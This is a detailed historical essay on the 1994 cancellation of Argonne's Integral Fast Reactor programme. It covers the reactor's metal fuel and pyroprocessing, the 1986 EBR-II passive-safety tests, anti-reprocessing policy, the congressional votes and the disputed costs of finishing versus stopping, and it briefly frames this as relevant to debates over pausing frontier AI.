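# The cancellation of the Integral Fast Reactor and what it suggests about halting or pausing frontier AI

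## The Integral Fast Reactor and how Congress funded it

The Integral Fast Reactor (IFR) was an American research programme, run from 1984 to 1994 by Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research centre with sites in Illinois and Idaho. It aimed to develop a safer nuclear reactor that would recycle its own used fuel on site. In 1994 President Bill Clinton's administration asked Congress to end the programme's funding, and Congress did so after the House and Senate had split on the question. Charles Till, the Argonne physicist who directed the programme, argued that finishing the work would cost no more than stopping it. In an often retold story, a White House adviser answered, "it's a symbol. It has to go." Both the cost claim and the quotation are less certain than the usual telling suggests. The episode is relevant to the current debate over whether to halt or pause frontier AI (the most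 capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), where people also disagree about what would be lost by stopping and what it would symbolise.

At its height the IFR employed almost 2,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. It was the research core of a wider federal programme, the Advanced Liquid Metal Reactor (ALMR), which also included a planned commercial design.

An IFR is a kind of breeder reactor, which can make more fissile material, usually plutonium, than it uses. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. But when a uranium-238 atom absorbs a neutron, it soon turns into plutonium, which can. "Fast" refers to the reactor's neutrons, which are not slowed down with water as they are in an ordinary reactor. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, trace the idea to Enrico Fermi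 and other wartime physicists, who thought uranium was so scarce that they had to get as much as possible out of every kilogram. By 1984 breeders had a bad reputation in Washington. Congress had just cancelled one at Clinch River in Tennessee, and Till chose a name for his project that avoided what a history from Idaho National Laboratory calls the "baggage-laden word breeder".

### How the reactor and its recycling were meant to work

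The fuel was a metal alloy of uranium, plutonium and zirconium, whereas most power reactors use a ceramic oxide. The zirconium was added to raise the alloy's melting point, which plutonium lowers. American designers had largely dropped metal fuel in the 1960s because uranium metal swells under irradiation and bursts the steel tube around it. *Reminiscences of Reactor Development at Argonne National Laboratory* (Till, 2007) describes the remedy Argonne had found by the early 1970s. Its engineers made the fuel pin narrower than the tube, so that it had room to swell, and filled the gap with liquid sodium to carry the heat across. The pin eventually stopped swelling because gas bubbles had spread through it and left it soft.

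The core sat in a large tank of liquid sodium. Sodium conducts heat very well and stays liquid at ordinary pressure, so it does not have to be kept under high pressure, as water does, but it reacts with air and water. A second loop of sodium carried heat from the tank to a steam generator, and the steam drove a turbine. Argonne National Laboratory already had a reactor of this type, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), which had run in Idaho since the 1960s and produced about 20 megawatts of electricity. It became the prototype for the Integral Fast Reactor.

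After three or four years the pins would come out to be reprocessed, a departure from American practice. Reprocessing is the chemical treatment of used fuel to recover material that a reactor can use again. The established method yields very pure plutonium, which its inventors wanted for weapons. Argonne's method, pyroprocessing, uses an electric current in molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Fades* describes the steps. Technicians working by remote control, in a sealed cell next to the reactor, would chop up the pins and dissolve them in a bath of cadmium and molten salt. Then, in a step called electrorefining, they would pass a current through the bath. Uranium, plutonium and the other heavy elements would gather on electrodes, while most of the fission products, the fragments of split atoms, stayed behind.

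What came off the electrodes was one batch of fairly pure uranium and another of uranium, plutonium and elements such as americium and curium. The technicians would cast both into new pins and put them back in the reactor. The rest was waste, to be sealed in metal and ceramic. Till and Chang (2011), in *Plentiful Energy*, say that this waste would stay hazardous for a few hundred years, against hundreds of thousands for ordinary used fuel, because the long-lived heavy elements would have gone back into the reactor to be split. (Yoon Il Chang was Till's colleague and successor at Argonne, so their book is the builders' own account.)

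They also say that it is scientifically impossible for the process to purify plutonium. Cochran and colleagues, long-standing critics of breeders, reply that a country with an IFR would hold tons of plutonium at each site, along with shielded workshops and people trained in plutonium chemistry who could finish the separation. They cite a 1992 study, commissioned by the Departments of Energy and State, that described several ways of getting relatively pure plutonium out of a pyroprocessing plant. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Till's claim is about the material as it leaves the electrodes, which would make very poor bomb material, while the critics are worried about what a government could do next with the same building and staff.

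### The tests of April 1986

On 3 April 1986 Argonne subjected EBR-II to the two cooling failures that most worried reactor designers. About 60 visitors watched, including 13 foreign specialists, according to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*, a conference paper about the tests.

The engineers had been working up to it for two years. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) lists 19 trials of lost coolant flow alone, the first at a sixth of full power. For the last and hardest trial, the engineers' cautious forecast put the hottest fuel cladding at 802°C, well over the usual limit of 715°C. So to find out how long the fuel could withstand the heat, they first heated fuel in furnaces and held one assembly hot inside the reactor until it failed.

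In the morning they took the reactor to full power and cut the electricity to the main pumps, as a blackout would. The pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. With less sodium flowing the core grew hotter, its materials expanded, more neutrons escaped without splitting anything, and the chain reaction died away. Power fell to the residual heat that radioactive decay gives off even in a stopped reactor, and the temperature came back down. In the afternoon they restarted the reactor and stopped the second sodium loop, so that the tank could no longer pass its heat to the steam plant: a loss of heat sink. The sodium entering the core warmed by about 42°C, which was enough to shut the reactor down. Neither test did any damage. (Till's 2007 lecture has the two tests the other way round, but the engineers' paper puts the pumps first.)

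The operators had disabled the normal shutdown devices, as accounts of that day usually say, but only for the first test. That morning, the team bypassed the automatic shutdowns, or scrams, that respond to a loss of flow, but installed a special one that would have driven in the control rods if the core had become too hot. Argonne National Laboratory's *EBR-II Transient Test Database* records that they also left a small auxiliary pump running on a battery. In the afternoon, the ordinary scrams stayed on. The reactor shut down both times without any scram firing.

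The result depended on metal fuel. Metal conducts heat so well that the fuel runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Oxide fuel runs much hotter and cools a lot when the power drops, which tends to push the chain reaction back up. Planchon and colleagues calculated that large metal-fuelled reactors would behave as their small one had. However, they ran the tests on a uranium alloy, not the plutonium alloy planned for the IFR, and the Idaho laboratory's history does not make this difference clear.

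The IFR was safety research in a fairly strict sense, because its staff had shown on a working power reactor that the core could survive a loss of cooling even if no operator acted and no control rod moved. The Department of Energy put out a press release, which hardly anyone noticed. 23 days after the tests, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Jerry Bishop, a science reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, remembered the press release and wrote about the two events together. Till and Chang credit his article with winning over congressional committees and bringing in enough money to speed up and broaden the work considerably, though they give no figures.

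Their comparison makes the IFR look somewhat better than it should. They treat Chernobyl as a loss of coolant flow, but a runaway power surge destroyed that reactor, and Planchon and colleagues had left power surges for later experiments. Chernobyl did not help the programme everywhere, either. Kotek (2016), then acting head of the government's nuclear energy office, wrote in *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor‑II Heat Removal Tests* that the tests had been lost in the media flurry. People who already opposed nuclear power took the accident as proof that they had been right about all reactors, including the IFR.

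### What was still unproven in 1994

The fuel was the most developed part of the project. Pins containing plutonium had reached a burnup of nearly 20 per cent, meaning nearly a fifth of the heavy atoms had split in a single pass through the reactor. No pin had failed. Argonne's goal had been 10 per cent, and commercial water-cooled reactors were reaching 3 or 4 per cent. Chang's slides, which the University of Tokyo has posted, list 660 pins containing plutonium and 16,800 made with uranium and zirconium.

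Work on recycling the fuel was well behind. Argonne had begun refining uranium fuel and had built full-size equipment for the uranium-plutonium alloy, but the programme ended before anyone could use it. In 2007 Till told the Canadian Nuclear Society that refining uranium and plutonium together had worked only at laboratory scale, and that doing it at real scale "may or may not be a difficult step". Nor had anyone completed the full fuel cycle, which was to burn the new fuel for about two years, recycle it, and burn the recycled fuel for two more. Till and Chang believed that another two years or so would have completed the principal elements. That looks optimistic if those elements included the full cycle, since the recycled fuel alone needed two years in the reactor and first had to be made by a process that no one had run at full size. The laboratory later made four larger runs with plutonium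 while cleaning up after EBR-II, and Till and Chang still wrote that the process needed more development.

The cost of pyroprocessing was also uncertain. Cochran and colleagues thought it looked even more expensive than conventional reprocessing, but there was no commercial plant to provide actual figures.

### The policy against reprocessing

Recycling also put the IFR at odds with a policy dating from the 1970s. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium it had separated with American help under the Atoms for Peace programme. Cochran and colleagues recount that France and Germany had meanwhile agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil, and that the US government suspected each buyer of wanting plutonium for weapons.

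President Gerald Ford responded on 28 October 1976. The White House's *Statement by the President on Nuclear Policy* (1976) says the basic problem is that a reactor makes plutonium as it produces power, and that chemists can separate it. Ford decided that reprocessing should wait until there was sound reason to think the world could manage the risk. A policy paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library states, "Avoidance of proliferation must take precedence over economic interests."

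His successor, Jimmy Carter, went further. Carter (1977), in *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*, deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and put off the date for commercial breeder reactors. He held that the country could run an economic nuclear industry without recycling plutonium. According to a history by a critic of the policy on the website of PBS, the American public broadcaster, Carter meant to set an example that other nations would follow.

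This aim explains much of the trouble Argonne later had. An example can influence other governments only through what they see, and a country that asks others to give up reprocessing is in an awkward position if it develops a new form of it at home, however impure the plutonium. Better chemistry could address the worry about theft but could do much less about the worry over precedent. Yet the IFR itself grew out of Carter's policy. The first studies came from an international review of fuel cycles that his administration had promoted, for which Argonne examined every feasible reactor and fuel.

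President Ronald Reagan lifted the hold on reprocessing, but by then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is U.S. Reprocessing Worth The Risk?*, reactor owners had learned how costly breeders would be. In September 1993 the Clinton administration came out against reprocessing again. People still dispute whether opposing it was wise. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, argued that two decades of experience had vindicated the policy, while Till and Chang point out that several other nations reprocess commercially. More recently, House appropriators have called for commercial reprocessing by 2033, according to Larson and Holt (2025) in *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

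### Money one year at a time

The IFR began with $2 million from the Department of Energy, after Till made the case for it to President Reagan's science adviser. From then on it depended on annual appropriations, the laws through which Congress provides money for a single fiscal year, which starts on 1 October.

The president sends Congress a budget request, which Congress can ignore. A subcommittee in each house holds hearings and drafts a spending bill, and the full House and Senate amend and pass their own versions. If the versions differ, a conference committee of members from both houses agrees on a single text. In the IFR's day, these committees usually met in private. Both houses then vote on the text, and it goes to the president to sign.

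Congress can end a programme funded in this way without passing a law to abolish it, simply by leaving its money out of the final bill. A national laboratory has no savings to keep the programme running until a better year. Till testified every year, often sitting beside opponents of the programme, and recalled that the votes were always close. Congress had funded the IFR for ten years, but in 1994 the Senate voted to continue it and the House voted to end it. The conference committee adopted the House's position, and the programme stopped on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year.

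The IFR also lost allies because Congress funded it one year at a time. In Frontline's *Dr. Charles Till*, an interview from about 1996, Till said electric utilities preferred to bury their used fuel in Nevada because an administration could cancel the IFR in any year, whereas a burial site was permanent. He thought their choice perfectly reasonable.

Arguments over whether to stop such a programme use a few recurring terms. A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered; by 1994 that covered everything Congress had paid for the IFR since 1984. Termination cost is what the owner must spend to close a programme safely, whether or not its work is finished. At EBR-II it included removing the fuel, draining the sodium, and treating the used pins, because the sodium inside them would give off hydrogen if water reached it in a repository. The extra cost of finishing is the cost of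 completing the work and then closing, minus the cost of closing at once. To mothball a facility is to shut it but keep it restartable. The Department of Energy did this with another sodium-cooled reactor, the Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State, which stood for years without fuel or coolant while its supporters looked for a new use for it.

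## How the programme was ended in 1993 and 1994

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993 determined to reduce the federal deficit, and nuclear research was one of the first things he proposed to cut. On 17 February, in his *Address Before a Joint Session of Congress on Administration Goals*, Clinton (1993) said that his government was eliminating programmes "no longer needed, such as nuclear power research and development". He was presenting a plan for more than 150 cuts, worth $246 billion in all, and added that many of these programmes had made sense in their time.

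People who worked on the IFR, or have written about it since, tend to remember a different speech. In his 2007 lecture, Till quoted the president as saying, "We will terminate unnecessary programs in advanced reactor development," in the State of the Union address of February 1994. *Nuclear Qualms*, a poster by White and Haack from Idaho National Laboratory's archives, gives almost the same words and the same year, although one of the two books it cites came out in 1993. Clinton gave the 1994 address on 25 January and did not mention reactors (Clinton 1994, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*). He said that his next budget would eliminate 100 domestic programmes, but named none of them. The prepared text, which his press office released as *Address Before A Joint Session of Congress*, does not mention reactors either.

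Clinton did dismiss nuclear research in front of Congress, but a year earlier than Till remembered and in words that covered the whole field. Till thought the line could only mean the IFR because he mistakenly believed it was the country's only programme in advanced reactor development. Congress was also funding a gas-cooled reactor, which had its own problems.

The administration's first plans for the IFR were milder than the speech suggested. A trade magazine article from the spring of 1993, *Clinton proposal a mix of ups and downs for nuclear*, forecast a $200 million cut in nuclear research for the coming year, mainly from gas-cooled reactors, liquid-metal reactors and nuclear power for spacecraft. Till said the government still supported the programme, though weakly, up to the end of that year. The main danger to the programme in 1993 came from the House of Representatives.

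### The first attempt to stop it

Members of Congress voted each time on the ALMR as a whole, and the IFR would go with it. Sam Coppersmith, an Arizona Democrat, led the attack. On 9 June he and two colleagues introduced a bill to end the programme by law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Breeder Reactor Termination Act of 1993* (1993) had to go to three committees, however, and the yearly spending bill offered a quicker way. Coppersmith proposed an amendment to take the ALMR's money out of it. The House debated the programme's funding on 24 June, according to the index entry in the Congressional Record's *Department of Energy*, and his amendment passed by 267 votes to 162. That count comes from the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Pork Barrel Spending* (1993), part of a scorecard on which this environmental group rates politicians. (The heading on the same page has 263 votes in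 favour.)

The Senate's spending committee put the money back, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) expected a compromise between the two houses. Before they could negotiate one, John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered an amendment on the Senate floor to end the programme. J. Bennett Johnston, the Louisiana Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on energy and water spending, moved to table it. Tabling an amendment in the Senate kills it without a vote on the amendment itself, so senators who wanted to keep the reactor voted yes. The motion passed by 53 to 45 on 30 September 1993.

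He was less successful that day in defending the gas-cooled reactor. Clinton had recommended ending it, and Senator Bill Bradley of New Jersey offered an amendment to remove its $22 million. Johnston tried to table that amendment too and lost by 41 to 58. The League of Conservation Voters pointed out that in 1991 the Department of Energy had compared 23 energy technologies for economic and energy potential, environmental impact and technical risk, and had ranked the liquid-metal reactor third from the bottom and the gas-cooled reactor fourth. The senators had saved the lower-ranked project, so the ranking can't have had much influence on their votes.

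The conference committee also continued the ALMR. AIP (1993) reported that Clinton signed the spending bill on 28 October. The IFR received $30 million for the year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Balancing Politics and Plutonium*.

The same bill ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that the Department of Energy was building in Texas. Early in 1993 a rough estimate had put its final cost at $10 billion, up from $8.3 billion in January, and its completion date had slipped from 2000 to 2003. AIP reported at the time that Jim Sasser, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, called it a "scientific pork barrel", an American term for spending that mainly benefits a politician's home district. The House voted against it on 24 June, the same day that it debated the ALMR. Congress cancelled the collider even though Clinton had asked for $640 million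 for it and the Senate committee had approved the full amount. The pressure to save money put every research project at risk, and it lasted. In December 1994, according to AIP's *Near Miss* (1994), Clinton proposed cutting $10.6 billion from the Department of Energy over five years, after rumours that he might abolish it altogether. But the wish to save money does not explain the fate of the IFR very well. In 1993 Congress gave up a project that the president wanted and kept a reactor that he barely supported, which cost about a twentieth as much as the collider that year.

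### A budget for closing down

In early February 1994 the administration sent Congress its budget for fiscal year 1995, which began that October. The only money in it for the IFR was for shutting it down. AIP's *Department of Energy FY95 Budget Request* (1994) describes how the department, under energy secretary Hazel O'Leary, was moving its attention towards energy efficiency and renewable sources.

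About a week later, on 14 February, the Department of Energy awarded its E. O. Lawrence Prize to Yoon Chang for his leadership of the IFR. "I can't see how the US would just turn away" from such a technology, Chang said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Gives Breeder Reactor Ax, Many Scientists Lined Up Against It*. The prize suggests that the department had no objection to the quality of the work. This is consistent with ending the programme, since a government can admire a piece of engineering and still decide that the country has no use for it.

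Till felt the change immediately. He recalled that opponents of nuclear power he had known since the Carter years now had posts in the administration, and that congressional staff who disliked the IFR began to gather votes to end it. He thought the programme's chances had "probably gone from the difficult to the impossible".

The House passed its energy spending bill on 14 June and again sought to end the ALMR. On the same day it voted by 241 to 188 to keep the $12 million for a gas-cooled reactor, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Pork Barrel — 1* (1994). The Senate had done the opposite nine months before, when it voted to drop the gas-cooled reactor and spared the ALMR.

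The administration repeated its case on 29 June, the day before the Senate was to vote. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1994) expressed disappointment that the Senate committee wanted to keep paying for research at EBR-II, and urged senators to stop the reactor and fund other energy work at Argonne.

Kerry again offered an amendment to end the programme, and Johnston again moved to table it. After several hours of debate, Johnston won by 52 votes to 46. This kept the programme alive, although retellings sometimes treat it as the vote that killed the reactor. The mistake is easy to understand, because the entry in a database of roll calls, Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 570* (1994), describes an amendment "to provide for the termination" of the programme and gives the result as 52 to 46 in favour. The 52 senators were voting to table the amendment. The League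 of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Pork Barrel* (1994) accordingly counts a "no" on tabling as the environmentalist vote.

The two houses had to settle their difference in conference. Phil Sharp, an Indiana Democrat, wanted the House to instruct its negotiators to insist on ending the ALMR. First he had to defeat a procedural motion, known as the previous question, that would have left them free to accept the Senate's position. On 1 August the House rejected that motion by 209 votes to 171, with 54 members not voting, and then passed Sharp's instruction by voice vote. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Pork Barrel — 2* (1994) says the House voted "by a wide margin" against the reactor that year and in several earlier years, whereas Till remembered a close vote. The League campaigned against the reactor, but the tallies support its account, as the House majority was about 100 votes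 in June 1993 and 38 in August 1994.

On 4 August the conferees ended the programme. Johnston said he would try to bring it back, according to AIP's *Recent Developments on DOD, DOE, NSF/NASA Appropriations Bills* (1994). At the same meeting the conferees agreed to pay Texas $65 million to settle its claims over the Super Collider.

The Senate vote barely changed, from 53 to 45 in 1993 to 52 to 46 in 1994, and the House opposed the reactor both times. The conference nevertheless produced a different result in 1994. This may have been because the president now wanted the programme closed and the House had told its negotiators not to give way. Till stressed the president's wishes, but he was not at the conference, and the House's instruction may have mattered as much.

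Argonne shut down EBR-II for the last time on 30 September 1994, after thirty years of operation. The Senate had first voted to save the programme exactly a year earlier.

### The two coalitions

The IFR's most dependable supporters were the members of Congress from Argonne's two home states, Illinois and Idaho. Some sat on committees that dealt with energy. Till was frank about why they helped: "We were their constituents." Johnston was the most powerful supporter from a state without an Argonne site. Till said that support for the programme had mostly followed party lines. Democrats controlled both houses, so the programme needed some Democratic support every year, and by 1994 too few House Democrats would support it.

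Till had also worked to give politicians a scientific reason for their votes. At the start of the programme he flew around the country to recruit a review committee, which included Manson Benedict, founder of the nuclear engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe. They examined the work every year and wrote a report, which reached the staff of the important committees.

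The nuclear industry was less enthusiastic. Till recalled that companies had enough to do trying to make progress with existing reactors, and that some felt threatened by a big push for a new kind. The electric utilities preferred to bury their used fuel, so Congress faced little commercial pressure to keep the IFR.

Kerry, Sharp and Coppersmith opposed the programme, as did environmental groups including the Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the Safe Energy Communication Council. In letters to Congress in 1993, these groups wrote that the reactor could add to stocks of "deadly plutonium", that reprocessing made large amounts of radioactive and toxic waste, and that burning waste in such reactors was neither safe nor feasible. The League's "Nuclear Pork Barrel" also attacked the programme as a waste of public money. This gave members who wanted to be seen cutting the budget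 a reason to vote against it, even if they cared nothing about plutonium.

White and Haack read ten of the letters and concluded that misinformed public opinion had helped to end a promising technology. The letters do omit what was new about the IFR. The League, for example, treated it as just another breeder and claimed that it would generate more high-level waste than it consumed, while Argonne's scientists expected it to leave a quarter of the volume that an ordinary reactor does. But we can't tell from ten letters how many votes the groups changed, and several of the programme's critics in 1994 were scientists who knew the design well.

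### The argument about weapons

The Christian Science Monitor reported in May 1994 that Department of Energy officials gave three reasons for closing the IFR. They wanted to save money, to concentrate on an advanced version of the ordinary water-cooled reactor, and to stay consistent with Clinton's opposition to plutonium reprocessing by the United States or anyone else.

Kerry called the IFR "dangerous from a proliferation perspective". He was drawing on a report that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a body of technical advisers to Congress, had published that month at Sharp's request. The OTA found that a country with an IFR would also have part of what it needed to make plutonium for weapons. Till answered that recycled IFR fuel would still have to go through a process like Purex, the standard method of reprocessing, before anyone could make a weapon from it. A country with a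 Purex plant could reprocess ordinary used fuel and would have no reason to use an IFR.

This is a good answer about the fuel but a weaker one to the OTA, whose point was about technology. A country with an IFR's workshops and trained staff might not yet have a Purex plant, but it would find one easier to build and run.

Argonne's scientists also argued that if other governments were going to reprocess whatever the Americans did, the United States would do more good by offering them a method that did not yield pure plutonium. About 1,000 tons of plutonium were already spread over 30 countries, and the amount was growing by 70 tons a year. Five countries were using Purex, and more had said they intended to. The administration hoped, as Carter had, that other countries would follow the American example and not reprocess. The five countries using Purex are evidence that the example had limited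 influence, though nobody could say how many others would have started reprocessing without it.

The OTA did not recommend closing the IFR. It found the claims for the technology "somewhat uncertain" at that stage, but thought that it "would offer considerable benefits" if Argonne could achieve what was claimed. It advised the government to settle a policy on disposing of plutonium before choosing between the IFR and other options. The administration had asked Congress to close the programme in February, before it had settled such a policy, and it still had none in late May.

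### Whether anyone needed the reactor

The case for a breeder had always depended on uranium being expensive, because a breeder costs more to build than an ordinary reactor. In the early 1990s uranium was plentiful and getting cheaper.

Supporters of the IFR then proposed other uses for it, and expert panels kept finding fault with them, as the Christian Science Monitor reported in February 1994. A staff member of a House committee called the IFR "a technology in search of a mission". In a March 1992 report, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory questioned the proposal to burn up used fuel from commercial reactors. In September 1993 the OTA disputed another proposal, to destroy the plutonium from dismantled warheads, and in January 1994 a National Academy of Sciences panel rejected it. The panel thought that reactors like the IFR would cost too much, were technically uncertain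 and would take too long to start up. It thought the government should instead burn the plutonium in the water-cooled reactors it already had.

That is a little unfair, because a machine can have several uses and the new ones its supporters proposed addressed real problems. But the scale of the used-fuel problem did count against them. In its May 1994 report, the OTA expected the IFR to be ready for commercial use in 2010. It calculated that ordinary reactors would by then have produced so much plutonium that 20 IFRs would need 100 years to get rid of it. Till replied that this was not necessarily bad, since the 20 reactors would supply enough electricity for a population the size of Texas's throughout that time.

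His reply justifies the IFR as a source of electricity rather than as a way to dispose of waste, so its cost matters again. John Holdren, the Berkeley energy professor who led the Academy's study, said that demand for electricity was growing slowly and that new power stations burning natural gas were cheap. Several scientists told the newspaper that an IFR would cost more to build and run than ordinary reactors or other familiar sources of energy. Chang thought that the administration had overestimated the costs. Neither side could prove its figures because no commercial IFR existed, but no utility was offering to invest its own money on the basis of Chang's.

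The OTA also hinted that the IFR's own waste could, in the long run, threaten groundwater as much as ordinary waste does. The main worry was technetium-99, a fission product with a half-life of 210,000 years. Till said that in ordinary waste it is an oxide that dissolves in water, but that in IFR waste it would be a metal that does not. Other long-lived elements, such as iodine-129, would be locked into zeolite, a mineral that he expected to resist water well. If he was right, the IFR had an advantage in disposal, although a country could also bury its used fuel without developing a new reactor.

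Chang's better argument was about the plutonium that already existed. "Just because we don't like the plutonium, it's not going to disappear," he said. Holdren and the Academy agreed with him that it was a danger, but disagreed that a reactor still years away was the right tool. They objected mostly to building IFRs, whereas Congress was voting in 1994 only on whether to finish the research. A government might reasonably finish research on a reactor that it does not plan to build soon, as insurance against a rise in uranium prices, but that insurance is worth less if the reactor is unlikely ever to be built.

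### The argument about savings

Till told The Christian Science Monitor that closing the IFR would cost as much and take as long as completing the research. "This is not a budget issue," he said. "It's an antinuclear issue." David Carle, press secretary to Senator Paul Simon of Illinois, called the programme a "political thorn" in the administration's side.

Till was probably half right. Clinton's 1993 speech and Till's recollections of who had joined the government support his view. However, while the Department of Energy wanted to close the IFR, it also wanted to put its effort into an advanced water-cooled reactor, which opponents of all nuclear power would be unlikely to support. Its officials seem to have objected to plutonium recycling in particular.

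The administration's own statement of 29 June 1994 supports him on cost. The White House plan to stop EBR-II and fund other work at Argonne needed $20 million more than the Senate committee had set aside. This was partly because the committee's figure for continuing the research was too low, as it counted on contributions from Japan that officials doubted would arrive. The administration suggested finding the extra money by cutting the gas-cooled reactor, hydrogen research and some projects that the committee had added. Ending the IFR was therefore not going to reduce government spending at Argonne in the first year, and any saving would have to come after the department had paid for the shutdown.

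## The cost of finishing, the cost of stopping, and what stopping led to

Till told The Christian Science Monitor in May 1994 that closing the programme and completing the research would each cost $450 million and take five years. People who retell the story of the IFR often make a stronger claim, that the government could have finished the research and mothballed the reactor for less than it spent on shutting everything down. Other people quoted very different sums, partly because they disagreed about what closing a reactor involves and partly because they had different plans in mind for continuing the programme.

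### What each estimate compared

Six months before Till's interview, advocates of the programme had put the extra cost of finishing at about $100 million. Their figure survives in *Shutting Down the Liquid-Metal-cooled Reactor (LMR) Program* (1993), a set of talking points for a lunch between John Gibbons, the president's science adviser, and Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary. The paper bears the date 13 November 1993, only 16 days after Clinton had signed the bill that kept the IFR going. In it Gibbons was to ask O'Leary to help him close the programme "as quickly and cheaply as possible". (Till, who thought the government still gave the IFR weak support until the end of that year, evidently did not know how far things had gone.)

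O'Leary's own Office of Nuclear Energy argued the other way. It said that unloading EBR-II would take three years whatever Congress decided. Argonne expected to finish demonstrating the fuel cycle in fiscal year 1997, so it could do the research in roughly the time it needed to empty the reactor. The $100 million was the added cost of the research, on top of the larger cost of removing the fuel. Gibbons's staff suspected that Argonne could remove the fuel much faster and more cheaply and wanted an independent group to look into it, but they had no figure of their own.

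So in November 1993 even the advocates thought finishing would cost somewhat more than stopping. By May 1994 Till put the difference at zero. Some of the $100 million may have been spent by then, since Congress had funded the work up to September, and money already spent no longer counts toward the extra cost of finishing.

They also seem to have meant different things by "finishing". The full demonstration that Idaho National Laboratory describes needed about four years in the reactor, with recycling halfway through. If started in November 1993, it could not have been completed before fiscal year 1997 ended, but it would have fit within Till's five years. By 1997 Argonne might have shown that its recycling equipment worked on real fuel, but it could not have shown that the recycled fuel lasted.

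Till's comparison also has a gap, because the newspaper's account doesn't make clear whether the $450 million for completing the research included closing the reactor afterwards. If it didn't, the government would still have had to pay to empty EBR-II and deal with its sodium after 1999, and finishing would have cost that much more than stopping. Mothballing would only have postponed this cost, and someone would have had to look after the reactor in the meantime.

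Neither Till's interview nor the White House paper contains the claim that finishing would be cheaper than stopping. A senator may have made it during the debate on 30 June 1994, but the people who knew the accounts best, and had every reason to make it, claimed at most that the two would cost the same. The closest support for it that year came from the White House, whose plan for Argonne needed $20 million more than the Senate committee had provided. That difference was for a single year, however, and included the cost of the replacement work.

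O'Leary gave a much larger figure, and hers favoured cancellation. According to an editorial in the Bangor Daily News, a Maine newspaper that wanted Congress to cancel the reactor, she said in the summer of 1994 that ending the programme would save $2.9 billion over 15 years. That is $193 million a year, about twice what Congress was then spending on the whole ALMR, so she can't have been talking about the cost of completing an experiment in Idaho.

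She was most likely counting the stages that would follow. The talking points describe a team at General Electric that was designing a large demonstration reactor, which the government would help to build from the late 1990s. Fifteen years from 1994 is also almost 2010, when congressional advisers expected the IFR to be ready for commercial use. The editorial gives no breakdown, so this is a guess, but if ALMR spending had stayed at $100 million a year, the saving would have been only $1.5 billion, which leaves another $1.4 billion to explain.

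| Who gave the figure | What they compared | Extra cost of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Till, May 1994 | Completing the research over five years, or closing over five years | None: $450 million either way |
| Advocates, November 1993 | Demonstrating the fuel cycle by fiscal year 1997, or only removing the fuel | About $100 million |
| Gibbons's staff, November 1993 | The same demonstration, or a faster and cheaper removal of the fuel | More than $100 million, with no total given |
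| O'Leary, summer 1994 | Continuing the ALMR for 15 years, or ending it | $2.9 billion |

These figures can all be roughly right at once. A supporter could truthfully say that finishing the research would cost almost nothing, while the secretary could truthfully say that continuing the programme would cost billions.

### The yearly budgets

The annual sums look just as inconsistent. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the IFR had received $30 million in the latest year and $730 million since 1984, an average of $73 million a year. The Bangor Daily News reported an appropriation of "nearly $100 million".

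Much of the gap arises because the larger figure was for the ALMR, not the IFR, and so included General Electric's design work as well as Argonne's research. But General Electric's work is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because $30 million would have been too little for a programme that had employed almost 2,000 people and was running a reactor. The $30 million probably covered only the research, with the cost of operating EBR-II and its neighbouring buildings listed elsewhere in the budget.

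The IFR ran throughout fiscal year 1994, and the Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget* suggests that termination money helped pay for it. Under energy research, the budget lists $107.8 million for "Termination Cost" in fiscal year 1994 and a request for $70.5 million for 1995. Gibbons's staff had complained that the programme's supporters in the Senate "keep converting termination funds into operating funds". The department would ask for money to close the reactor, and the senators would let Argonne use it to keep the reactor going. The budget summary does not name the programmes under that heading, so some of the money may have belonged to other projects, such as the gas-cooled reactor.

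Till's $450 million comes to $90 million a year for five years, so he was evidently counting something close to the larger total, which includes staff and buildings. The Bangor editorial also said that breeder research had cost $9 billion so far. That figure must include decades of work on earlier reactors, since the IFR had cost less than a tenth as much.

### When finishing is worth the money

The $9 billion and the $730 million were sunk costs by 1994 and should have had no influence on the decision. What should have counted was the value of the result and the extra cost of getting it. If V is the value of the result, F the cost of completing the work and then closing, and S the cost of closing at once, the rule is to finish if

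V > F − S

A high closing cost does not by itself justify finishing. In the same 1993 bill that continued the IFR, Congress set aside $640 million to close the Superconducting Super Collider, more than the $515 million it had provided for the project the year before. The Department of Energy then asked for another $180 million. But the collider still needed billions of dollars to complete, far more than it cost to close, so Congress could save money by stopping.

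For the IFR, Till's figures give F − S = $450 million − $450 million = 0, and then the government should finish if the result is worth anything at all. On the advocates' figures from November 1993 the result has to be worth more than $100 million. If Gibbons's staff were right that Argonne could empty the reactor for, say, $50 million less, S falls by that amount and the result has to be worth more than $150 million. (The $50 million is only an illustration.)

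The value of the result was also uncertain, because the demonstration might have failed or the country might never have wanted the reactor even if it worked. If the demonstration had a one in two chance of succeeding, and there was a one in ten chance that anyone would later want to build IFRs, the chance of both would be one in twenty. A working IFR would then have to be worth at least $2 billion in that case to justify an outlay of $100 million. A fleet of breeders could easily be worth that to a country that had run short of cheap uranium, but would be worth very little if uranium stayed cheap.

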